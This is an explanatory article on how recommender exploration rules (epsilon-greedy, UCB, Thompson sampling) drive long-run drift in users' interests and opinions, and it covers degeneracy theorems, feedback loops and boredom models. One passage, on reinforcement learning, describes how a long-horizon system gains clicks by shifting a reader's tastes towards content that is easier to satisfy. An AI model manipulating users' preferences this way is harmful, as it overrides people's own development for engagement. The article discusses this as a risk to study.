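# How a learning system's exploration strategy affects long-run drift in its users

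## What does it mean for a system to explore, and for its users to drift?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of articles, videos, songs or products, the few that a particular person will see. Most such systems learn from feedback by recording what people click, watch or skip and using that record to pick the next items. An AI assistant that adjusts to its users' ratings works in much the same way. All of these systems have trouble with items on which they have little data. Showing only the items that have done well so far, which computer scientists call exploitation, teaches the system nothing about the others. The system can learn about those by showing them to people, which is called exploration, but some people will then get poor recommendations. The exploration rule determines when the system explores and when it exploits.

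Users change too. They pick up and drop interests, shift their opinions, and stay or leave, and some of these changes happen because of what the system showed them. Since the exploration rule partly determines what users see, it may also partly determine how they change. The mathematics of exploration, which dates back to 1933, mostly leaves out this possibility.

### The bandit problem and regret

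The standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes it as a protocol with K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward, which is between 0 and 1. The algorithm has to estimate the average reward μ(a) of each arm a. On a news site the arms might be headlines, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

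Regret measures how well an algorithm does. It is the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm:

R(T) = T × μ(best) − Σ μ(aₜ),

where aₜ is the arm played in round t and the sum runs over all T rounds.

For example, a feed might have two topics, cooking and astronomy, and one reader who clicks on 40% of cooking posts and 60% of astronomy posts. Each cooking post gets 0.2 fewer expected clicks than an astronomy post, so a feed that showed only cooking posts for 1,000 rounds would have a regret of 200.

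A system that never explores can get stuck on one topic. Suppose it starts by showing one post on each topic, and the reader clicks the cooking post but skips the astronomy post. With these click rates, that happens about 16% of the time. The average is now 1 for cooking and 0 for astronomy, so a greedy system, which always picks the highest average, shows cooking. Cooking's average then falls towards 0.4, but it can never reach zero after that first click. Astronomy's average stays at zero because the system collects no new data on it, so the system shows cooking forever.

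Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) prove in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that this case is typical. Their model has no recommender. People arrive one after another, see everyone's past results and choose for themselves, as users of an AI tool might when they share what worked. Each person makes several choices and so has some reason to experiment. But for any fixed number of choices per person, the group still abandons the better of two options with positive probability, and expected regret grows in proportion to time.

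*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains when greedy systems get trapped. This happens when there is a decoy, a false model of the rewards that is correct about the arm the system is now choosing but wrongly makes that arm the best. More data on that arm cannot expose the error. Greedy choice does succeed in some settings, notably when users are sufficiently diverse and the system's model relates their features linearly to rewards. According to the paper, designers still like greedy systems because exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, while the benefit goes mostly to later ones.

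### Three exploration rules on one feed

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest way to make a greedy system explore. With probability 1 − ε the system shows the topic with the highest average feedback, and with probability ε it picks a topic at random. At ε = 1 it becomes uniform random choice, which ignores feedback and often serves as a baseline.

UCB, for upper confidence bound, involves no chance. It scores each arm as

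average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the round number and n is how often the system has played that arm, and it plays the highest score. The bonus shrinks as n grows. An arm can therefore score well because it has paid well or because the system has barely tried it.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses beta distributions for clicks. Each arm starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes every click rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. A click adds 1 to the first parameter and a skip adds 1 to the second.

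We now run all three on the feed, starting from the unlucky opening. To keep the comparison fair, we fix the reader's responses in advance. The reader clicks the first cooking post and skips the next two, but skips the first astronomy post and clicks the next two. We set ε to 0.1. The brackets give cooking's number first, and the Thompson draws are plausible outputs of a random-number generator.

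| Round | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooking, click | cooking, click | cooking, click |
| 2 | astronomy, skip | astronomy, skip | astronomy, skip |
| 3 | cooking (averages 1 and 0), skip | cooking (scores 2.48 and 1.48), skip | cooking (draws 0.71 and 0.28), skip |
| 4 | cooking (0.50 and 0), skip | cooking (1.68 and 1.67), skip | astronomy (0.39 and 0.52), click |
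| 5 | astronomy (random pick), click | astronomy (1.37 and 1.79), click | astronomy (0.44 and 0.63), click |
| 6 | astronomy (0.33 and 0.50), click | astronomy (1.43 and 1.84), click | cooking (0.58 and 0.41), skip |

Epsilon-greedy and UCB show the same posts here, but for different reasons. Epsilon-greedy switched to astronomy this early by chance. While cooking led, astronomy had a 5% chance of appearing in any round, so the typical wait would have been far longer. Given these responses, UCB was certain to switch in round 5, because the bonus for astronomy kept rising while it wasn't shown.

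Thompson sampling falls somewhere in between. In round 3 it has a one in six chance of showing astronomy. That chance rises to 30% after the skip that follows, and to about 76% by round 7. These figures are also the probabilities, given the evidence so far, that astronomy is the better topic. Russo and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three arms. The system has tried two of them 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would split its random trials evenly, so it would keep testing the arm with 400 successes, which has almost no chance of being best.

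The rules also differ in long-run regret. If ε stays at 0.1, the feed keeps showing the worse topic in 5% of rounds no matter how much evidence it gathers, and the survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes that any constant ε makes regret grow linearly. Shrinking ε over time fixes this. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Slivkins gets regret of order T^(2/3) from a shrinking ε and √T from UCB, and shows that no algorithm can beat √T on every problem. Shrinking ε faster can make regret logarithmic in T, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), but the designer must supply a number smaller than the gap between the best arm and its nearest rival, and that gap is usually part of what the designer wants to learn. Thompson sampling dates from the first paper on the bandit problem, in 1933, but the first proof that its regret is logarithmic came in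 2012.

### When the feed changes the reader

All these guarantees assume that the probabilities of rewards stay fixed. In Slivkins's basic model, each arm's rewards come from one unchanging distribution, and each visitor to the news site comes from one fixed population. Russo and colleagues say their success probabilities are "fixed over time, and therefore can be learned by experimentation". Empirical comparisons often make the same assumption. Li (2025), in *Horizon-Sensitive Performance Analysis of Bandit Algorithms in Movie Recommendation Systems*, treated film genres as arms and gave each a fixed reward probability. After a million rounds, Thompson sampling had a regret of about 7,500, against 12,000 for UCB. This result is useful if tastes don't change, but the simulated viewers could not tire of a genre.

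Bandit theory includes models with changing rewards, and Slivkins lists some in which rewards follow a random walk and others in which an adversary picks them. But the random walk doesn't depend on what the system shows, and the usual regret measure in the adversarial case takes the sequence of rewards as given, so it doesn't account for how different recommendations would have changed the user. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of the fixed-reward assumption in bandit-based recommenders that found it violated.

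Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, write down what the standard theory omits. One turn of their loop goes as follows:

1. The system has a model θₜ of the person and uses it to show items aₜ.
2. The person, whose actual interests are μₜ, gives feedback cₜ, such as clicks.
3. The system computes a new model θₜ₊₁ from θₜ, aₜ and cₜ.
4. The person's interests move to μₜ₊₁, which may depend on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ.

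An ordinary bandit algorithm has only the first three steps and treats μ as a constant. With the fourth step, the system's choices change the μ it is learning. In some models μ can move arbitrarily far from its starting value, which Jiang and colleagues call degeneracy.

The interests μₜ are one example of a user state, meaning anything in a person that affects future responses and can change with what the system shows. Dean and colleagues define such states generally, with one equation for how the state changes and another for how it produces behaviour. In their toy example, the state is a viewer's attention span. At each step, the new attention span is half the old one plus the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention settles at 2, which gives a watch time of 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time falls at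 once to 1, then gradually towards 0.5 as attention declines. This decline in attention accounts for a third of the total loss in watch time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to AI more widely. It treats a person's preferences as a state that varies over time and adds a separate variable for how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input, so that the way it asks can itself shape what a person wants.

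Jiang and colleagues turn an interest level μ into a click probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−μ). In the two-topic feed, the reader's click rates of 40% for cooking and 60% for astronomy correspond to interests of about −0.4 and +0.4. Suppose, for illustration, that each post raises interest in its topic by 0.1, clicked or not, and that the greedy system locks onto cooking as before. After eleven rounds it has shown ten cooking posts and one astronomy post, and the reader's click rates are about 65% for cooking and 62% for astronomy. Because cooking is now the favourite, anyone who measured regret afresh at this point would find nothing wrong with the feed.

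If the system had instead shown ten astronomy posts and one cooking post, the same reader would click on 80% of astronomy posts and 43% of cooking posts. So this reader has no single best topic until someone specifies which version of the reader counts. Exploration also does more here than in the textbook bandit, where a trial post affects only the system's estimates, because each trial post in this feed also adds 0.1 to the reader's interest in its topic.

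The size and even the direction of such effects are open to dispute. Dean and colleagues find some models in the literature in which preferences move towards recommended content and others in which they move away from it, for instance out of boredom. In the rule Jiang and colleagues simulate, a click moves a user's interest one way and a skip moves it the other way. A feedback loop can also narrow a system's estimates, and its recommendations with them, without changing the user's tastes. Jiang and colleagues call the narrow selection a "filter bubble" and the reinforced interest an "echo chamber", and evidence of a filter bubble does not establish an echo chamber.

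### Whose change, and compared with what?

User drift can mean a change in one person's state (individual drift) or a change in the mix of people using the system (population drift). Population drift can happen even if nobody's tastes change.

The average click rate can change because readers' tastes change or because some readers leave. For example, the feed might have 100 readers, 60 who click on 80% of astronomy posts and 40 who click on 30%, for an average of 60%. If half of the second group gives up on the feed, the average among the remaining readers rises to 67.5%. A designer who watches only the average would mistake the loss of 20 readers for a growing taste for astronomy. Exploration could contribute to either process, since a trial post may create a new interest or may be the one that drives an impatient reader away.

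People also change for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as having children, moving house, or reading about an eclipse in the newspaper. Attributing drift to a system requires comparing how a person changed with how they would have changed without it, and nobody observes both. The data can also be misleading. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points to work that learns from data what drives users' preferences but focuses on outside causes, not necessarily on the shifts that recommendations produce.

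Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a baseline for "natural" preference change. Ideally, they suggest, it would be the change in someone who could see and process all available content and had full control over their own development. No such person exists to provide data, so they substitute a user who receives random recommendations. This is workable and prevents the system from favouring particular items, but a random feed can still influence its users. It shows them topics in proportion to what the catalogue holds, so a catalogue full of cooking content will lead some of them to take up cooking.

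Drift is not necessarily bad. A student who comes to enjoy proofs has drifted, as has someone who learned to like olives, and a person whose beliefs never responded to new information would be badly off. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that works to keep preferences static. They object that the usual engagement measures put no value on preference change, good or bad, so a system could overwrite a person's tastes entirely and still score well if the person kept clicking. Distance from the starting point can be used to flag a change for inspection, but not to determine whether the person is better or worse off for it.

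### From bandits to reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, the algorithm's actions don change the rewards available in later rounds. In each round it tries either to earn reward now or to gather information that will help it earn the same kind of reward later. Reinforcement learning adds a state, which the algorithm's actions can change and which affects future rewards. The learner then maximises something like r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r is the reward in each round and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ = 0, the learner is myopic, meaning it maximises only the next reward. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) therefore presents the bandit as the simplest form of the exploration problem, and introduces epsilon-greedy and UCB there before moving on to richer settings.

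The difference is large for a reader who can drift. If the reader starts with the original interests, and each cooking post raises their interest in cooking by 0.1 while their interest in astronomy stays fixed, a myopic learner that knew the current click rates would show astronomy every time and collect about 60 clicks in 100 rounds. Showing only cooking collects fewer clicks at first, but its total pulls ahead at round 18 and reaches about 91 by round 100. A learner that takes later reward into account can therefore collect more clicks by increasing this reader's interest in cooking.

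Click counts don't show whether a system has introduced someone to a lasting pleasure or manipulated them. Carroll and colleagues worry about manipulation because systems that optimise over long horizons have an incentive to shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Myopic systems lack that incentive but still change people's preferences, because a post affects its reader whether or not the algorithm accounts for that effect.

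An incentive also has no effect on a learner's behavior until the learner finds it. On this feed, a single random cooking post from an epsilon-greedy rule raises the cooking click rate by only about two percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from the noise in individual clicks. The higher-reward plan requires a long run of cooking posts that looks like a mistake for the first 17 rounds, so a rule that explores one post at a time may never try it.

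## When do a user's interests run to an extreme whatever the system does?

Changing the exploration rule can protect users only if their interests would develop differently under another rule. Jiang and colleagues looked for conditions under which the choice of rule can't protect them. They began by removing the recommender's choice of items, supposing that the system has a single item and shows it forever. If a user's interest in that item still goes to an extreme, the cause must be how the user reacts to it, and the system can decide only how often to show it.

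### Weak and strong degeneracy

A person's interest μ in an item has no upper or lower limit in this model. On the same logistic curve as in the two-topic feed, an interest of 0 means a click rate of 50%, 2 means 88% and 5 means 99.3%. The total change in a person is the distance

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √ Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))²,

where the sum runs over all items a. In the two-topic feed, the reader whose interest in cooking rose from −0.4 to 0.6 and whose interest in astronomy rose from 0.4 to 0.5 has moved a distance of about 1.

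A user's interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, their distance from the starting interests grows past any bound, though it may shrink again in between (lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞). They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, for any bound, the distance eventually stays above it (lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞).

If a user's interest rises by 0.01 each time a fair coin lands heads and falls by 0.01 each time it lands tails, it will eventually pass any level, but it will also keep returning to where it started. It is therefore weakly but not strongly degenerate. It also moves away slowly, and after 10,000 tosses it is typically only about 1 from its starting point.

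A user whose interest in an item grows without limit becomes almost certain to click on it, and one whose interest falls without limit becomes almost certain to skip it. Because click rates can't go above 100% or below zero, most of this drift would barely change behaviour. Doubling an interest of 5, for example, raises the click rate from 99.3% to 99.995%. Jiang and colleagues note that their results also apply to interests on a bounded scale, where "extreme" means approaching an end of the scale.

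### Two theorems about a single item

Each time the system shows the item, interest changes by a random step:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ),

where ξₜ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and f can be almost any function. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the step from μ is at most x.

Theorem 1 gives a condition for weak degeneracy. It requires a threshold μ° such that interest always has a chance of rising when it is at or above μ°, F(μ, 0) < 1, and a chance of falling when it is at or below μ°, F(μ, 0) > 0. F must also be continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ. Continuity rules out any positive probability that interest stays the same, and it prevents the chances of rising or falling from approaching zero within a bounded interval.

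To prove it, put the threshold at zero and take any interval from −B to B. By continuity, there is a single small number ε > 0 such that, with probability at least ε, interest rises by at least ε from anywhere in the upper half of the interval and falls by at least ε from anywhere in the lower half. A run of n = 1 + B/ε such steps carries interest out of the interval, and the probability of such a run is at least εⁿ wherever the person starts. Since the system keeps showing the item, there are infinitely many opportunities for such a run, and the probability that none succeeds is at most (1 − εⁿ)(1 − εⁿ)… = 0. B was arbitrary, so interest leaves every bounded interval.

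Theorem 2 adds two conditions and concludes that interest goes to plus or minus infinity for good. The first is that no single step exceeds some fixed size. The second is that steps far from zero go outward on average, with the average step above some fixed ε > 0 when interest is high enough and below −ε when it is low enough.

The proof splits each step into its expected value and a surprise, the difference between the actual step and that value. Far from the middle, the expected outward movement over n steps is at least εn. The surprises average zero and have limited size, so their total grows more slowly than n and the expected movement eventually exceeds it. A person who starts far enough out therefore has a better than even chance of never returning to the middle. By Theorem 1, anyone who does return will leave again, with another better than even chance of staying away, so the probability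 of returning every time is zero.

In the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, a click raises interest in an item by δ and a skip lowers it by δ. If φ(μ) is the click probability, the expected step is

δφ(μ) − δ(1 − φ(μ)) = δ(2φ(μ) − 1).

With δ = 0.01, the average change in interest per showing is zero at an interest of 0, about 0.0076 at an interest of 2, and close to 0.01 at much higher interests, so Theorem 2 applies. A person whose interest changed by exactly this average each time would need about 350 showings to go from a 60% click rate to 88%.

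The theorem doesn't determine which extreme a user reaches. Under this rule, a user whose interest in an item starts at 0 is as likely to end up averse to it as devoted to it. If the interest starts at 0.1, which gives a click rate of 52.5%, the chance of aversion is still about one in six, because a few early skips can push the interest below 0. Two people who start with identical tastes could therefore end up at opposite extremes by luck.

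### Reactions without chance

Interest can also run away without any randomness. The simplest case in Jiang and colleagues is linear:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b.

When k isn't zero, interest has one resting point, −b/k, and the solution is μₜ = (μ₀ + b/k)(1 + k)ᵗ − b/k. Whether interest approaches the resting point or moves away from it depends on whether repeated multiplication by 1 + k shrinks or enlarges a number.

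| Value of k | What interest does if it starts away from −b/k |
|---|---|
| Between −2 and 0 | Settles at −b/k |
| 0 | Moves by b at every showing |
| Above 0 | Moves away from −b/k, faster and faster |
| Exactly −2 | Alternates between two values forever |
| Below −2 | Swings from one side of −b/k to the other, ever more widely |

Suppose k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, which puts the resting point at 1. After 50 showings, a person who starts at 1.1 reaches about 12.7, while a person who starts at 0.9 falls to about −10.7. If k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, the resting point is still 1, but both people converge to it. Jiang and colleagues label the case where k is below −2 as weak degeneracy, though it also meets their definition of strong degeneracy because the distance from the start tends to infinity.

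They also describe a person whose interest rises whenever it is above a moving threshold and otherwise falls or stays put. If the threshold never moves further in a step than the interest does, an interest that starts above it stays above it. If the interest's steps also add up to infinity, it degenerates strongly. A person whose standards lag behind their enthusiasm would behave this way.

### Why no exploration rule is safe in a fixed catalogue

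The theorems assume that the system keeps showing the item. With a fixed candidate pool, any exploration rule must do this for at least one item. Suppose the pool holds m items and the system shows one per round. After T rounds, some item has been shown at least T/m times, by the pigeonhole principle. As T grows without limit, at least one item must therefore appear infinitely often. This holds equally for epsilon-greedy, UCB, Thompson sampling and uniform random choice. If the person's interest in that item is degenerate, these rules can delay its move to an extreme but can't prevent it.

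The argument concerns the worst case. A system that happened to settle on items with stable appeal would cause no degeneracy, but Jiang and colleagues point out that a designer can rarely tell which items those are. Their model also leaves out the option of showing nothing, which real systems have.

Jiang and colleagues extend the argument to pools that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but they are wrong to say that some item must appear infinitely often here too. Suppose the pool has n items after n² rounds. The system could show item 1 once, item 2 three times, item 3 five times and so on, and retire each item after its run, so that no item ever returned. However, item 100 would get 199 showings in a row and item 1,000 would get 1,999, so in the worst case the changes in interest would have no upper limit. Their conclusion still holds, because for infinite pools they define degeneracy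 by the largest change in interest in any one item. A fixed cap on showings per item is impossible when the pool grows this slowly, but possible when it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, since the system could then show every item once and move on.

This remedy works only if the new items appeal to different interests from the existing ones. A news site can publish hundreds of articles a day without adding a topic. If the tenth cooking article appeals to the same interest as the first nine, the set of topics stays fixed as the pool of articles grows, and the pigeonhole argument applies to the topics.

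### Items that correct themselves

Weak degeneracy is much less alarming than its name suggests. If δ is negative in the click-and-skip rule, each click lowers interest and each skip raises it. A person might find every episode of a series slightly disappointing and grow curious again after skipping one. The expected step δ(2φ(μ) − 1) then points back towards zero from both sides. Theorem 1 still applies, because at any level of interest there is some chance of a step outward, but Theorem 2 doesn't, because there is no outward push.

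How far does such an interest stray? In the long run it must cross between any two neighbouring levels equally often in each direction, which fixes how much time it spends at each level. The share of time at μ is proportional to

cosh(μ/2) × exp(−μ² / (2|δ|)),

which is very nearly a bell curve with a standard deviation of √|δ|. For δ = −0.01 that is 0.1, so the click rate stays between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. Interest will pass 1 eventually, and 10, and 1,000, as weak degeneracy requires. But starting from zero it would need on the order of 10²³ showings to reach 1 for the first time. At one showing per second, that is hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

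Jiang and colleagues draw each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, then state that by Theorem 2 interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. As printed, this doesn't follow, because about half of the items get a negative δ and interest in them hovers near zero. Even when δ is positive, interest diverges only if the system keeps showing the item. A system that shows only the same five items leaves interest in the others unchanged. Drawing only positive values of δ would fix the sign problem. The error probably matters less for systems that learn to favour what people click, since items with a negative δ never stay popular for long.

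Self-correction can still change a person a good deal. Someone who starts with an interest of 1 in such an item, and so clicks 73% of the time, will drift towards 50% and stay there, losing an interest they used to have. Neither definition of degeneracy is designed to capture that loss, because both concern only whether the distance grows without limit.

### Noise and lapses of interest

People are less consistent than these rules imply, because their moods change and they drop hobbies. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, asked whether either kind of irregularity would stop the feedback loop. They kept the click-and-skip rule but drew δ from between 0 and 0.01, so that every item reinforces itself. They used the strong definition of degeneracy.

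They first added random noise, averaging zero, to a person's interest before each decision to click. The noise slows the loop but doesn't stop it. It pulls the average click rate towards 50%, but the rate stays above 50% as long as underlying interest is positive, so interest still grows on average. At an underlying interest of 1, noise of up to 3 in either direction lowers the click rate from 73% to 65% and cuts the expected growth per step by about a third. In simulations with Thompson sampling over 2,000 rounds, the highest interest kept growing at every noise level they tried, though more slowly as the noise increased.

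Lapses of interest have a stronger effect. Suppose that at each step, with probability q, a person's interest falls back to a fraction s of its current value plus a fraction 1 − s of a starting value. If s = 0, the reset is complete. Khritankov and Pilkevich list possible causes such as satisfying the interest, finding a competing one or losing access to the item. They show that average interest then stays below

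average δ × (1/((1 − s)q) − 1).

The bound is calculated as if every showing led to a click. At each step, average interest then gains the average δ and loses a share (1 − s)q of its total, and it levels off when the gain equals the loss. With δ between 0 and 0.01, the average δ is 0.005. For complete resets with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.005 × 99, or about 0.5. For probability 0.001, it is 0.005 × 999, or about 5. These figures assume an average starting interest of zero, and a higher starting average would raise them by the same amount.

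The two bounds, 0.5 and 5, correspond to clicking 62% and 99.3% of the time. So if people lose interest only once in a thousand showings, their average interest can be extreme in practice despite the bound. The bound also limits only the average, not each person's interest at each moment. With a reset probability of 0.01, about one person in twenty will have gone 300 showings without a reset, long enough to gain 1.5 if they clicked every time. Very long runs without a reset will eventually occur, so these interests remain weakly degenerate even though their average is bounded.

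Both results assume that the system has settled on a fixed set of items. Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) and random choice never settle, but the bound held for them too in the simulations. The more important unknown is q. Khritankov and Pilkevich say that it would have to be estimated from real behaviour, and by their formula a tenfold error in q changes the answer about tenfold.

In later work, *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) modelled a learning system whose predictions reshape all the data it receives. They give conditions under which its prediction errors either shrink to zero or spread out without limit, and they class the shrinking errors as a positive feedback loop. A recommender could therefore become more accurate because its users have become more predictable, and a designer who tracked only accuracy would see this as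 an improvement.

### When one item's appeal spreads to others

The models so far treat a user's interest in each item as separate. Most large recommenders rely instead on the principle that liking one item predicts liking similar ones. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues criticised the earlier theory for ignoring these links between items, and for assuming that every item appears infinitely often without saying how the system picks it. They studied matrix factorisation, which describes each item by a short list of numbers, x, that might measure how comic or violent a film is, and each user by a matching list, u. An item's score is the product u·x, which the logistic function turns into a predicted chance that the user will like the item.

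In this model, the user always reacts a little more strongly than the system predicts. If an item's score is 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a positive response, but a moderately suggestible user responds positively 79% of the time. Because approval is higher than predicted, the system raises the score. The user then responds more strongly than the new score predicts, so the score rises again. Negative scores fall further in the same way.

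They prove that two conditions are enough for this to continue at every step. The items must differ from one another in every direction that the system can represent (the matrix of item features has full rank), and the user's list must not start at exactly zero. These conditions are enough because each expected update multiplies u by a matrix that stretches it in every direction. The only resting point is a user with no preferences, and even a slight preference moves the user away from it. If the features are also uncorrelated and equally scaled, each item's score grows in size and keeps its sign, so mild likes and dislikes become strong ones.

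A quantity can grow at every step and still stay bounded, as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... rises forever without reaching 2. The proof holds for any schedule of learning rates, including ones that shrink so fast that the updates add up to a finite change, and u stays bounded under those. The model also builds in much of its conclusion by defining the user's true preferences as an exaggeration of the system's current estimate. A person with firm tastes would pull that estimate back.

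In simulations with invented items and with film and song ratings, u kept growing and predicted click rates moved towards 0 or 1. The effect of exploration was less clear. When Kalimeris and colleagues made the system favour high-scoring items more strongly, recommendations narrowed faster in all cases, but u grew faster only on the real ratings and grew more slowly on the invented items. Removing items from the catalogue didn't help much either. When a user was drawn to a rare kind of content, the system kept showing more of it even after the researchers had cut its share of the catalogue from 1% to 0.1%.

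Limiting exposure for the individual user looked more promising. Kalimeris and colleagues ran a three-week test on Facebook with about 37,000 people in each group. For users who had been seeing a lot of borderline nudity in recommended videos, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. These users saw progressively less of it than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test did not measure whether their tastes had changed, and the lower scores would by themselves explain why they saw less.

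*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) suggests why measures to reduce harm need a model of changing tastes. In the paper's model, if tastes are fixed, the list that gets the most clicks also does the least harm, so adding a penalty for harm changes nothing. The penalty matters only when the system accounts for how its recommendations affect what the person will want later.

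### Boredom as a force in the other direction

All of these models leave out short-term boredom, such as tiring of a favourite song after hearing it five times in an afternoon. Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, let an item's reward depend on how often the system has shown it recently. A showing one step ago counts 1, two steps ago 1/2, three steps ago 1/3, and so on back to a cut-off. They checked the idea on a public set of 100,000 film ratings. The average ratings of comedies, action films and thrillers fell as people rated more of the same genre in a short time. Ratings of dramas first rose and then fell, as though people needed to watch a few before becoming interested.

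This suggests that repetition can reduce enjoyment, but the dates in the data show when people rated the films, not when they watched them. Ratings would decline in the same way if people rated their favourite comedies first, even if they weren't bored. Warlop and colleagues also don't regard boredom as a change of taste, because the viewer would still like the genre if the system showed it less often.

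In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) model boredom that builds up when an item is repeated and fades when it isn't. Each item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. At every step the system adds 1 to s if it has just shown the item, then multiplies the result by a number γ below 1. The reward is b − λs, where b is the item's reward when fresh and λ is how strongly satiation lowers the reward. With b = 3, λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, and ignoring noise, showing the item repeatedly gives rewards of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, falling towards a floor of 0. If the system stops showing it, satiation halves at every step and the reward climbs back towards 3. The reward can't rise or fall without limit, because part of the satiation wears off at every step.

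Boredom also changes what a greedy system does. Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same b, λ and γ, a system that always picks the item with the highest current reward cycles through the whole catalogue, and that no other plan earns more reward. The user therefore gets variety even though the system never explores. When items differ, a system that plans ahead may do better by holding back a favourite for a while. In one simulation of strong boredom by Warlop and colleagues, a greedy policy showed the better of two options 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the best policy.

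Whether boredom or reinforcement has the stronger effect may depend on the timescale. A listener can be sick of a song this week and still like its genre more than they did a year ago. None of these papers measures both effects in the same people, so they don't show which would be stronger over months of use.

### Stable people in an unstable loop

Jiang and colleagues conclude that degeneration depends on the user's internal dynamics, and that a recommender "can only slow down or accelerate the process". That is true in their setting, where each item's effect on a person's interest doesn't depend on what else the system shows. The conclusion is different in newer models without this restriction.

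De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a person with an opinion x between 0 and 1 who moves part of the way towards whatever the system shows:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ,

where r is the position of the recommended content and α, between 0 and 1, is how easily the content sways the person. Nothing in this person is unstable. Shown moderate content at 0.6 forever, they settle at 0.6. But suppose the system shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, because people engage more with what they agree with. With α = 0.1, a person who starts at 0.55 is at about 0.84 after ten rounds and heads for 1, while a person who starts at 0.45 is at about 0.16 and heads for 0. The extremes come from the rule, and a different rule would avoid them.

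The designer's goals can have the same effect even when the system plans perfectly. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study people whose opinions would settle down if left alone. Their system gets credit for engagement and pays penalties for polarisation, for moving opinions away from where they would have settled, for effort, and for recommending things far from the user's current view. If the weights are the same for all users and topics, and leaving aside a further penalty for treating neighbours differently, the problem is well behaved when

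(p + m)(e + m) > (g/2 + m)²,

where g is the weight on engagement, p the combined weight on polarisation and displaced opinions, e the weight on effort and m the weight on mismatch. With p = e = 1, this simply requires g to be below 2. Above that, the policy that best meets the stated goals may let opinions grow without bound, and in some cases no best policy exists.

A feedback loop that settles down can still change people's opinions. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) models opinions that move under the influence of both a person's contacts and a recommended value. If the part of the update that depends on the recommendation changes less than one for one with a person's current opinion, everyone converges on the recommended value. No interest degenerates, but people who used to disagree all end up with the view the system chose. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025)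 likewise adds social ties to the models of echo chambers.

Most of these models assume that people keep responding in the same way however far they have moved. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) instead considers people who notice the drift and consume less of what the system offers. In that model, unlike people who never adjust, they can avoid being drawn to the platform's position. They give up some content they would have enjoyed, but in some cases they still end up better off.

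## Which exploration rule moves a user's interests fastest?

In a fixed catalogue, no exploration rule can guarantee that a person's interests stay away from the extremes, but some rules push them there much faster than others. Jiang and colleagues measured the difference by simulating one user with five recommenders. Each recommender chose from a catalogue of 100 items and showed five at each step. The results were averaged over 30 runs of 5,000 steps each.

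The simulated user follows the same click-and-skip rule as before. Each item has a random step size δ between −0.01 and 0.01, and most of the drift occurs in the half of the catalogue where δ is positive. The user's starting interests are random numbers between −1 and 1, so the user at first clicks on each item between 27% and 73% of the times it is shown.

Two of the recommenders are oracles, benchmarks that receive information a real system would have to learn.

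| Recommender | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Those the user likes most at the moment |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws, starting from Beta(1, 1) for every item |
| UCB | Any it has never shown, then those with the highest average plus bonus |
| Random | Any five, with equal chances |

Degeneracy speed is the distance between a user's current and starting interests, divided by the number of steps. It was highest by a wide margin under the Optimal Oracle, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB, and Random. Under every recommender except Random, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

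The Optimal Oracle is optimal for moving interests but not for long-run clicks, although Jiang and colleagues write that it maximises both. It chooses items without regard to whether the user likes them, and an item with a large δ is as likely to end up hated as loved. On average, the user will learn to always skip about half of its five items. The paper's plots show interests diverging in both directions under this policy. A system designed only to maximise clicks would behave more like the Oracle.

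### What the long-run formulas predict

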